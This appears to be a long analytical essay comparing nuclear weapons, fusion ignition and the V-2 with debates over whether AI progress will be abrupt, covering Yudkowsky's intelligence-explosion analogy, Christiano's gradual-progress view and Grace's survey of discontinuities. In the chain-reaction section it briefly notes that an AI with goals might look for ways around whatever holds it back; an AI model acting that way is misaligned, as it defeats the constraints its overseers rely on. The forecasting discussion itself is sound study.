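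Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, about 500 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb and more than 40 times that of any earlier test. But nobody could have dropped it on a target, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later called it "a hydrogen installation". It weighed about 82 short tons (74 metric tons), according to Ford (2015), a physicist who worked on the project, and it stood on a Pacific island that the explosion destroyed.

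Its energy per kilogram was less impressive than its yield:

10,400,000,000 kg of TNT / 74,000 kg ≈ 140,000

times that of TNT. Two weeks later the United States dropped a 500-kiloton fission bomb from an airplane. It weighed about 3.9 metric tons, so it released about 130,000 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. Seven years of improvements to fission bombs had nearly caught up with the first hydrogen device before it was built.

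On 27 March 1954, 17 months after Mike, the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb it later deployed in numbers. One model from that year weighed 18 metric tons and yielded 13.5 megatons, equivalent to 750,000 times its own weight in TNT. A B-36 bomber still needed changes to its bomb bay to carry such a bomb.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union instead tested a device the size of the Nagasaki bomb that used some fusion and yielded 400 kilotons, a twenty-fifth of Mike's yield. The long wait for a usable American fusion weapon was therefore partly due to the purpose of the Mike test, which was to show that large-scale fusion would work. Mike's builders could ignore weight because the United States already had fission bombs to defend itself with.

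The extra yield was also worth less than it seems. The area damaged by blast grows as the 2/3 power of the energy, so 500 times the energy covers about 63 times the area, and few cities were big enough for a bomb that powerful to be necessary. Even in wartime, a government that has a finished weapon may not see much value in using it. The United States was fighting in Korea when it tested Mike, and it had hundreds of fission bombs, but it used none of them.

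### The Soviet bomb

The first Soviet bomb, a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, yielded about 22 kilotons on 29 August 1949, two years and eight months after the first Soviet reactor started. The United States had taken two years and seven months to get from Chicago Pile-1 to Trinity. The Soviet program had stolen plans and knew that the bomb would work, while the American one had more money and an undamaged economy. The almost equal times suggest that neither program's advantages could greatly shorten the work of building large reactors and separating plutonium.

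The Soviet program used prison labor and paid Soviet prices, so its cost in dollars is hard to state. In 1950 American intelligence estimated that the program employed 330,000 to 460,000 people, mostly in uranium mining.

The Soviet Union did not have a usable nuclear force until well after its first test. At the time of the test, it had enough plutonium for only one bomb. By outside estimates, it had about five bombs at the end of 1950 and 50 two years later. It first dropped an atomic bomb from an airplane in October 1951, almost 26 months after the first test. The bomber, a copy of the B-29, could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight.

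But the test had political effects well before then. American military intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. According to Correll, the air force had predicted one by 1952, the army in 1960 and the navy in 1965. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September and decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb four months later. A weapon meant to deter can become valuable as soon as an opponent learns of it, even if there is only one, because the opponent expects more. The Soviet government would have needed bombs and a way to deliver them for an attack like the one on Hiroshima.

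### Fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny amount of hydrogen fuel. On 5 December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, as Thomas reported in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022). This was the first fusion experiment to release more energy than it delivered to its target, a result physicists call ignition.

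Ignition has a threshold, because the fuel must get hot and dense enough for the energy from fusion to heat the rest of it. Output rose steeply near that point, though the laser's energy changed little:

| Date | Fusion energy (megajoules) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 0.05 |
| Spring 2021 | About 0.17 |
| 8 August 2021 | 1.35 |
| 5 December 2022 | 3.15 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 |
| 7 April 2025 | 8.6 |

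The first two values follow from *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* (Hall, 2021), which gives the August 2021 result as 8 times that spring's and 25 times the 2018 record. The last two are from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The 2025 shot released about four times the 2.08 megajoules of laser energy it received. It was still the record in March 2026 (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*).

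None of this has produced electricity worth selling. The facility, which cost around $3.5 billion, draws about 300 megajoules from the grid to fire its lasers for each shot, so even the record shot returned less than 3 percent of the energy used. Converting all 8.6 megajoules from that shot into electricity would yield 2.4 kilowatt-hours, worth about 25 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Crossing the threshold brought a much larger gain in fission than in laser fusion. Once k, the neutron multiplication factor, exceeded 1, Fermi's group could raise the power of its pile from half a watt to 200 watts just by letting the reaction run. Livermore's laser needs a new target for each shot, and each target holds a tiny amount of fuel.

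Early forecasts badly underestimated the threshold. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls predicted in the 1960s that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took 2,000 times as much. Frisch and Peierls had underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235 by a factor of about 30, but their bomb was still worth building once the estimate was corrected.

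The US government funds ignition research mainly for its nuclear weapons program, where the price of electricity matters little. The country stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the National Ignition Facility's main job is to provide data on whether US warheads still work. In October 2025, researchers used a fusion shot there to expose samples of weapons-grade plutonium to intense neutron radiation. In 2022, the government was spending $580 million a year on this type of fusion for the weapons program, while the Department of Energy had requested $3 million for research on it as an energy source.

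The next large gain is some years away. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics had forced the laser down to 1.9 megajoules by February 2026. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could start running in 2032 and produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, about a tenth of the electricity the lasers use now. The NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, approved the project in April and justified it by the needs of the stockpile (NNSA, 2026).

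### The V-2

Germany's V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive up to 320 km. It first flew successfully on 3 October 1942, reaching an altitude of about 85 km. Germany first fired it at Paris and London 23 months later, on 8 September 1944.

The size of this jump depends on the comparison. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles (120 km) away with shells that rose 25 miles (40 km). Grace counts the gun as a large jump in altitude, since the previous record was around one mile, but does not list the V-2 as another. The rocket roughly doubled the gun's altitude, but it was a much greater advance in how much explosive it could carry that far, because the gun's shells held only about 7 kg.

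As a weapon, the V-2 was a poor use of resources. Germany fired about 3,000, which delivered roughly 3,000 tons of explosive. American bombers dropped more than half that weight on Tokyo in one night in March 1945. The rockets killed about 5,000 people, probably fewer than the number of prisoners who died building them.

Estimates of the program's cost differ widely. A low one is about $500 million at wartime prices, a quarter of the cost of the American bomb program, while Ord puts it above the full cost of that program. Even the low figure comes to

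$500,000,000 / 3,000 ≈ $167,000

per ton delivered, nearly eight times what Oppenheimer's figure implies for ordinary bombing.

By 1944 few German bombers could get through to London, but no defense could stop a V-2 rocket in flight. However, the rocket often missed its aiming point by several kilometers, so its one-ton warhead was nearly useless against anything smaller than a city.

Nuclear warheads later removed much of this weakness. By the cube-root rule for blast, a one-megaton warhead does the same kind of damage 100 times as far away as a one-ton warhead, so a rocket carrying one needs only modest accuracy. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Grace calculates that such missiles cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been a waste of money when they carried chemical warheads, but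 nuclear warheads made them one of the most important weapons in the world.

### The cases compared

| | American fission bomb | Soviet fission bomb | American hydrogen bomb | Fusion ignition | V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | July 1945 | August 1949 | November 1952 | December 2022 | October 1942 |
| No useful device below a threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for power | No |
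| Very large gain just above it | Yes | Yes | In yield, hardly per kilogram | No | Partly |
| Relieves a binding constraint | Partly | Yes | Partly | No, for power | Partly |
| Buyer almost indifferent to cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for weapons research | Yes |
| Production and delivery ready | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| War under way | Yes | No | Yes, in Korea | No | Yes |
| Time until usable | 3 weeks | About 2 years | 17 months | Not yet, for power | 23 months |

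The time until usable ends at first combat use for the American fission bomb and the V-2, at the first air drop for the Soviet bomb, and at the test of a deployable design for the hydrogen bomb.

Readiness best explains the short interval, because only the American fission bomb fully met that condition. This explanation is nearly true by definition, since a weapon comes into use quickly when everything else is finished. It is more useful to ask why the United States finished everything else first.

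The threshold partly explains why the three coincided, because both the United States and the Soviet Union had to build factories before they could test a bomb. The size of the factories also mattered, since it determined how soon a second bomb could follow. In August 1945 the United States expected to make about three bombs a month, enough to replace the material used at Trinity in ten days. A plant a tenth as large would have taken 100 days.

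The Americans trained bomber crews and chose targets before the test because they were at war and expected the bomb to work, not because the threshold required it. The V-2 shows that war and generous funding are not enough to make a weapon ready for use soon after its first demonstration. Germany was at war throughout the rocket's development and still needed almost two years after the first successful flight to make it reliable, produce it in quantity and train units to fire it.

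The jump was large for a different reason. The threshold kept fission bombs from starting out weak, as a new energy source can even when its potential is enormous. AI Impacts gives the example of jet-powered cars, which can go much faster than piston-engine cars, although the first to beat them did so by only a little. Fusion in the laboratory also began with tiny amounts of energy.

A jump in value seems to depend most on the user's situation. The same energy per kilogram was worth far more to a country at war in 1945 than it was in 1952 in a hydrogen bomb too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Nuclear power was likewise worth more in the submarine *Nautilus* than in early power stations, because no other engine could do what the navy wanted.

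Grace's survey of 37 trends also suggests that a jump in one technical measure often doesn't bring a similar jump in value. Measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including small and doubtful ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The three measures that came closest to measuring net value had none, though three is a very small sample.

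Five cases cannot establish which conditions are necessary. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations are missing from the table. Some of the conditions also depend on each other, since a war makes a government care less about cost and more about having everything ready. The cases are not independent either, because the Soviet and hydrogen bombs both grew out of the American fission bomb. All five are also famous, so it is easy to overlook little-known failures and slow successes. Grace warns of a similar bias in the survey, because most of its trends came from people's suggestions of where a discontinuity might be.

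### Heavy spending or a threshold?

A rival explanation is that the American government compressed much ordinary progress into a few years. In the three years before its major commitment, the United States spent about $5 million a year on the bomb. At that rate, the $1.9 billion program would have taken almost 380 years. If progress depends more on money than on time, such a program should produce a jump of several centuries.

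Spending alone does not explain why the advance looks abrupt, because the jump remains when progress is measured against dollars instead of years. The largest nuclear explosion stays at zero until the program has spent well over $1 billion, and then it is 21 kilotons. The gradual progress was in measures other than explosive yield, such as the neutron multiplication factor k and the supply of fissile material.

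AI Impacts draws a similar conclusion by imagining a history in which people know about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and spend a tiny amount on weapons each year. They would have no nuclear weapons for a long time, and then powerful ones. Later programs provide some real evidence. They generally cost much less than the American one, but Britain's first test in 1952 yielded about 25 kilotons, France's in 1960 about 70 and China's in 1964 about 22. This evidence is imperfect because these countries already knew that the bomb worked, and none wanted a weak one. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was probably a partial failure and yielded less than a kiloton, but that was still equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

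The V-2 had no such threshold, and even with heavy spending its engineers had to build smaller rockets first. The German army's engineers flew a small rocket to about 2 km in 1934, and a later one reached about 12 km before the V-2 reached 85. Their progress was fast, and they spent more as the rockets grew. The superconductors of 1986 and 1987 are evidence that a sudden jump can happen without anything like the Manhattan Project. These materials carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and the highest temperature at which one worked rose from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero within about a year.

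Spending may still have made the first bomb more practical. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that under less pressure the builders would probably have made at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. Such a device need not have been much weaker. As with Mike, it could simply have been too heavy. A 21-kiloton device that weighed as much as Mike would have released

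21,000,000 / 74,000 ≈ 280

times the energy of its own weight in TNT. At the faster rate of progress in explosives between 1840 and 1942, that would still have been a jump of about 400 years, compared with about 600 for the real bomb. Haste and scarcity could therefore account for a good part of the jump in energy per kilogram, but most of it would have remained.

The threshold may also help explain the spending. AI Impacts compares the choice to buying toothpaste that comes only in a large bucket. Someone who would have preferred a small tube may still buy the bucket. Governments could not buy a small nuclear weapon, so they had to pay for a large program or have none. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that nobody had considered the investment earlier and turned it down. Physicists came to think the bomb was possible only a few years before its use, when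 it already seemed worth a significant share of national income, so governments did not spend a long period waiting for a known technology to become cheaper.

AI Impacts also suggests that the United States kept paying for speed until atomic bombs cost about as much as ordinary explosives for the same energy. This would explain why the two prices were so close, but the program's records do not support it well. The program's leaders worried about time and Germany, and they did not set their budget by the price of TNT. The price comparison is also uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

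Funding most clearly affected when the first bomb was tested. With a tenth of the budget, the United States would probably have tested it well after the war, but the explosion could have been just as large.

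## How the case is used in arguments about AI

People who argue about abrupt progress in AI draw on different parts of the history of fission. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a reactor reaching the point where its reaction sustains itself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks physics explains why the bomb did not develop that way. Katja Grace counts the bomb as one of the sudden jumps in a survey of many technologies. The history gives each of them some support, but weak AI systems are already useful, whereas a piece of uranium below the critical size does not explode at all.

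### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses Chicago Pile-1 to introduce the question of when this would happen. The argument for an explosion goes roughly as follows:

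- AI becomes good enough to do AI research.
- Its research produces better AI, which does better research.
- If each improvement leads to another at least as large, progress sustains itself, as a reactor does once k reaches 1.
- AI completes each round much faster than people could, so it soon becomes far more capable than they are.

The pile shows that a tiny change in a multiplier can turn a process that dies out into one that keeps growing. It gives no evidence that AI research has a high enough multiplier, or that the rounds would be short. Yudkowsky accepts this and says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also points out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the pile would reach the threshold, while nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. He had earlier used the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*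 to show how a regular cycle can produce a sudden change.

The 2013 paper sets out three scenarios, using k for the return on improving AI:

| Return | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing work | AI improves a little, then levels off |
| k just above 1 | AI adds to the work of the whole economy, as earlier inventions did | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles every month to a year |
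| k far above 1, with short rounds | AI can quickly rewrite its own software or get more computers | AI becomes vastly more intelligent in a short time |

In the first scenario, an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log w. If w is 1,000, the first round returns 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 raises the next return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

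In the last scenario, an AI improves by rewriting software and does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory, which corresponds to a reactor that no longer needs its delayed neutrons. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes feedback through software, better chip designs and making more chips. According to the paper, power is likely to be spread more widely if the process needs all three, because more companies and countries would own a part of it.

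Even a small dependence on a slow step may greatly slow a process, as it did in Chicago Pile-1. Less than 1 percent of the neutrons from fission were delayed, but the chain reaction needed them to grow, so it grew slowly enough for Fermi's group to control by hand. If AI progress similarly required new chip factories, the time needed to build them would limit its speed, however fast the software work became.

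### Does AI have a counterpart to k = 1?

The philosopher David Chalmers has stated a condition that comes close. Yudkowsky quotes his version, in which any increase in a system's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. But intelligence has no agreed unit. While Fermi could measure the k of his materials in a small pile months before he built a reactor, AI researchers have no equally good way to tell how close they are to such a threshold.

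AI also behaves differently below the threshold. Suppose that human researchers make one unit of progress a month, and that each unit lets AI contribute another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. By the same sum that applies to neutrons, total progress is

1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 units

a month. If each unit led to another 0.9, the total would be 10. Just before Chicago Pile-1 reached the threshold, it was multiplying its neutrons more than a thousandfold, but this was of no practical use because the source was so weak. AI research starts with thousands of skilled people, so even doubling their output would be worth a lot of money.

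AI could therefore have large effects well before its progress became self-sustaining, and people would probably notice them. The amount of warning would depend on how fast the multiplier rose. People would see research speed up year after year if the multiplier took five years to go from 0.5 to 1, but they might see very little if one new method raised it from 0.5 to 1.1 in a month.

Progress in AI could also change the multiplier itself. Extra neutrons did not improve the graphite in Fermi's pile, but better AI might do better research and so raise the return on the next round. It might also use up the easy ideas and lower the return, so AI research could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with goals might look for ways around whatever was holding it back, whereas a pile of uranium will not push a control rod back out.

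Grace objected in 2015 that people who cite nuclear weapons often confuse the abrupt change inside a single pile when it reaches the threshold with the jump in explosive energy from TNT to the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the pile, so the size of the jump from TNT is not evidence for the analogy.

Grace also argued that the threshold could explain only a tiny part of that jump. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first explosion. Even if explosives had improved steadily over that time, they would have gained about a thousand years of ordinary progress every year. This is a good argument about the overall speed, but because of the threshold, people saw one enormous improvement in 1945 instead of a series of better bombs from 1939 onward.

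### Do weaker versions come first?

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over from the economist Robin Hanson as the leading defender of gradual progress. He argues that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He concludes that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful AI arrives.

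Christiano has proposed a test of this view. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so. His view is more gradual than Yudkowsky's, but it still implies the fastest economic growth in history.

He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the usual pattern. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he gives two physical reasons. First, there are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Second, because of the chain reaction, a bomb maker cannot save much money by accepting a weaker or less reliable bomb.

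In a table of energy sources that AI Impacts used, the best chemical fuel, compressed hydrogen, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram. The weakest nuclear source, tritium, stores about 584,000, some 4,100 times as much. Christiano says he would be largely persuaded that AI will jump if someone had arguments this strong. Grace likewise sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

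The bomb might not be an exception to gradual progress if the measure is cost. AI Impacts notes that theories of gradual progress make a stronger prediction about cost-effectiveness than about energy per kilogram, and it finds no clear jump in energy per dollar. It suggests that progress might be smoother on the measures people care about most because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Christiano estimates that even with the whole cost of the wartime program included, the bombs killed people about as cheaply as firebombing did.

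This defense makes the theory of gradual progress harder to test, because its supporters can usually find some measure that rose smoothly. One reader of Christiano's post objected that energy per dollar doesn't capture the bomb's military value, and proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead. On that measure, the bomb was a clear jump for a single aircraft but a smaller one for an air force that could already send hundreds of bombers to a city in one night.

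Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that an early version of a technology can be nearly complete and still have almost none of its effect. An hour before Chicago Pile-1 reached the threshold, the physicists' pile was almost good enough but generated no useful power. He also argues that the Wright brothers' earlier machines were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower, and that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built anything like a spaceship. Christiano answers that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at science, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI as useful as they can.

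The history of the pile supports Yudkowsky's general point that a technology can improve steadily for years and produce nothing anyone wants until the end. Nobody could have sold a nuclear weapon with k at 0.99, for example. But AI has not followed that path. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Customers paid for systems that still needed people to direct and check much of their work.

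This supports Christiano's claim that weaker versions come first, but not necessarily his conclusion. AI could generate hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and still make a sudden leap later, perhaps by finding a much better way to do its own research. His forecast also requires the weaker systems to become powerful enough to double the world economy within four years, and to stay at that stage long enough to do it.

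### How often jumps happen

Grace and AI Impacts use their survey of technological trends to estimate how often jumps happen. People can use that frequency as a starting estimate of how likely a jump is in AI, then revise it based on what they know about AI specifically.

AI Impacts found that 12 of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 percent, had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. The bomb was the most dramatic case in the survey, but leaving out explosive energy would lower the estimate of how common such jumps are only slightly, to 11 of 37, or 30 percent.

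The 32 percent is probably too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It also covers the whole recorded history of each trend, sometimes thousands of years. The average was about one clear, large jump per thousand years in each trend. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given 20 years is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent

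This figure may be too low for a modern technology, since most of the jumps happened after 1800. But the same survey can make a jump look fairly likely or very unlikely, depending on the period considered.

The result also depends on how people divide technology into categories. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an AI Impacts researcher compared the two projects' lists and found that three of the seven clearest candidates in both had large jumps, which is more than 32 percent. But some categories were as broad as robotics, and a category counts as having jumped if any one technology in it did, so the chance for a single technology could be much lower.

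AI Impacts also examined two measures of AI. It found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in accuracy at labeling images, even in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an important competition by a wide margin. These results don't rule out large sudden advances, because ten years of progress is a great deal in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every year, an advance has to multiply it by about 1,000 to count as a ten-year jump, so a sudden 100-fold improvement would not count.

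A low base rate is also poor evidence against a jump when someone has found a mechanism that would cause one. Suppose that in 1940 a historian gave explosives a 1 percent chance of a huge jump within ten years. The historian then reads Frisch and Peierls's memorandum and judges that an argument this strong is 100 times as likely to exist if a jump is coming as if it isn't. The probability of a jump rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. People who disagree about abrupt AI progress mostly disagree about how good the evidence for a mechanism is, and the frequency of past jumps does little to settle that.

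Self-improvement is only one possible cause of a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about the average speed of the fastest ocean liners of a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Grace explains that airplanes kept getting faster while their range slowly increased. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the record speed for a crossing about fourfold. Someone who followed both speed and range could have predicted this jump.

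Something similar could happen with AI that carries out long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes only 0.6 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent. A steady fall in the error rate would look like a sudden gain to anyone who cared only about finished tasks. In practice, AI systems can often notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the change more gradual.

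### Can experts see a breakthrough coming?

Yudkowsky also uses early nuclear physics to argue that people should not wait for experts to announce that powerful AI is near. Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and less than four years before Fermi produced a chain reaction, he thought one was unlikely. If someone about to make a breakthrough can think it is far away, outsiders will be even less able to tell when it is close. On this argument, AI researchers' doubts would be weak evidence that powerful AI is decades off.

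The two physicists support this conclusion, but Yudkowsky picked them because they were wrong in the same direction. Others expected too much of nuclear energy, as Nuckolls did with laser fusion and Strauss with cheap electricity. Some experts did anticipate the bomb. Szilard took the chain reaction seriously from 1933, and the British government had a fairly good forecast of the weapon four years before Trinity. A government in 1941 could have learned more from that forecast than from physicists' general impressions.

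*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, is about what people could reasonably have believed before they knew about fission. One speaker expects explosives to keep improving gradually, and the other fears a catastrophic leap. In a comment comparing this with AI, a reader points out that people could see the Sun had a much more powerful source of energy than any explosive, though they did not understand it. Similarly, the reader says, humans show that general intelligence is possible, but not whether machine learning will reach it in a single leap.

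The Sun would have given people good reason to study new sources of energy, but little idea of when they would arrive. It runs on fusion, which people first used in a large explosion in 1952 and still have not used in a commercial power station. Human intelligence similarly gives little information about when advances in AI will come.

### Is AI ready to use as soon as it works?

The United States could use the first atomic bomb quickly because it had already trained the crews and prepared the base. AI companies have made similar preparations for part of their market. They already have data centers and hundreds of millions of online users, so a better model can reach customers on the day of its release. A reader of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* says that the United States needed years after 1945 to mass-produce bombs, while copying software is trivial. Running the copies still takes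 chips and electricity, which can be scarce.

The delay is probably shortest in AI research, because the company that builds a model can use it before anyone outside has seen it. Yudkowsky notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that nearly all the remaining time goes to getting it to patients. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly change when patients got them. He expects regulation to delay many economic uses of AI, so he thinks very powerful AI could arrive before it has much visible effect on the economy.

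### AI in late 2026

As with fission, the date of AI's first demonstration depends on what counts as a demonstration. Computers have played chess and recognized images for decades, and some programs now contribute to AI research. If the milestone is research that sustains itself, those programs are more like Fermi's early piles than Chicago Pile-1, the first to sustain a chain reaction. By late 2026, no company had announced AI research that continues without people.

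AI performance has risen very fast. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, predicted that models would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed that by July. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

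These errors do not show that AI jumped ahead of its earlier trend. If something doubles every year and forecasters expect it to double every two years, it will surprise them even though its growth rate never changes. Test scores can also exaggerate a change, because many problems of similar difficulty may become solvable at about the same time. Finding a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense requires comparing the results with the previous trend, not with predictions.

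The value of AI has risen quickly for the companies that sell it, but much less visibly for the whole economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to double.

The productivity figure is consistent with AI having had some economic effect, since growth might have been lower without it and customers may get much more from AI than they pay for it. But even $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3 percent of an economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. AI would have to spread much further, or become much more useful where people already have it, to cause the growth that Christiano predicts.

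Future progress could be very fast without a single jump. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. This sustained faster progress would put technology 90 years ahead of its old trend by the end of the decade. People would have more time to respond than they had between Trinity and Hiroshima, but far less than they had for most earlier changes of that size.
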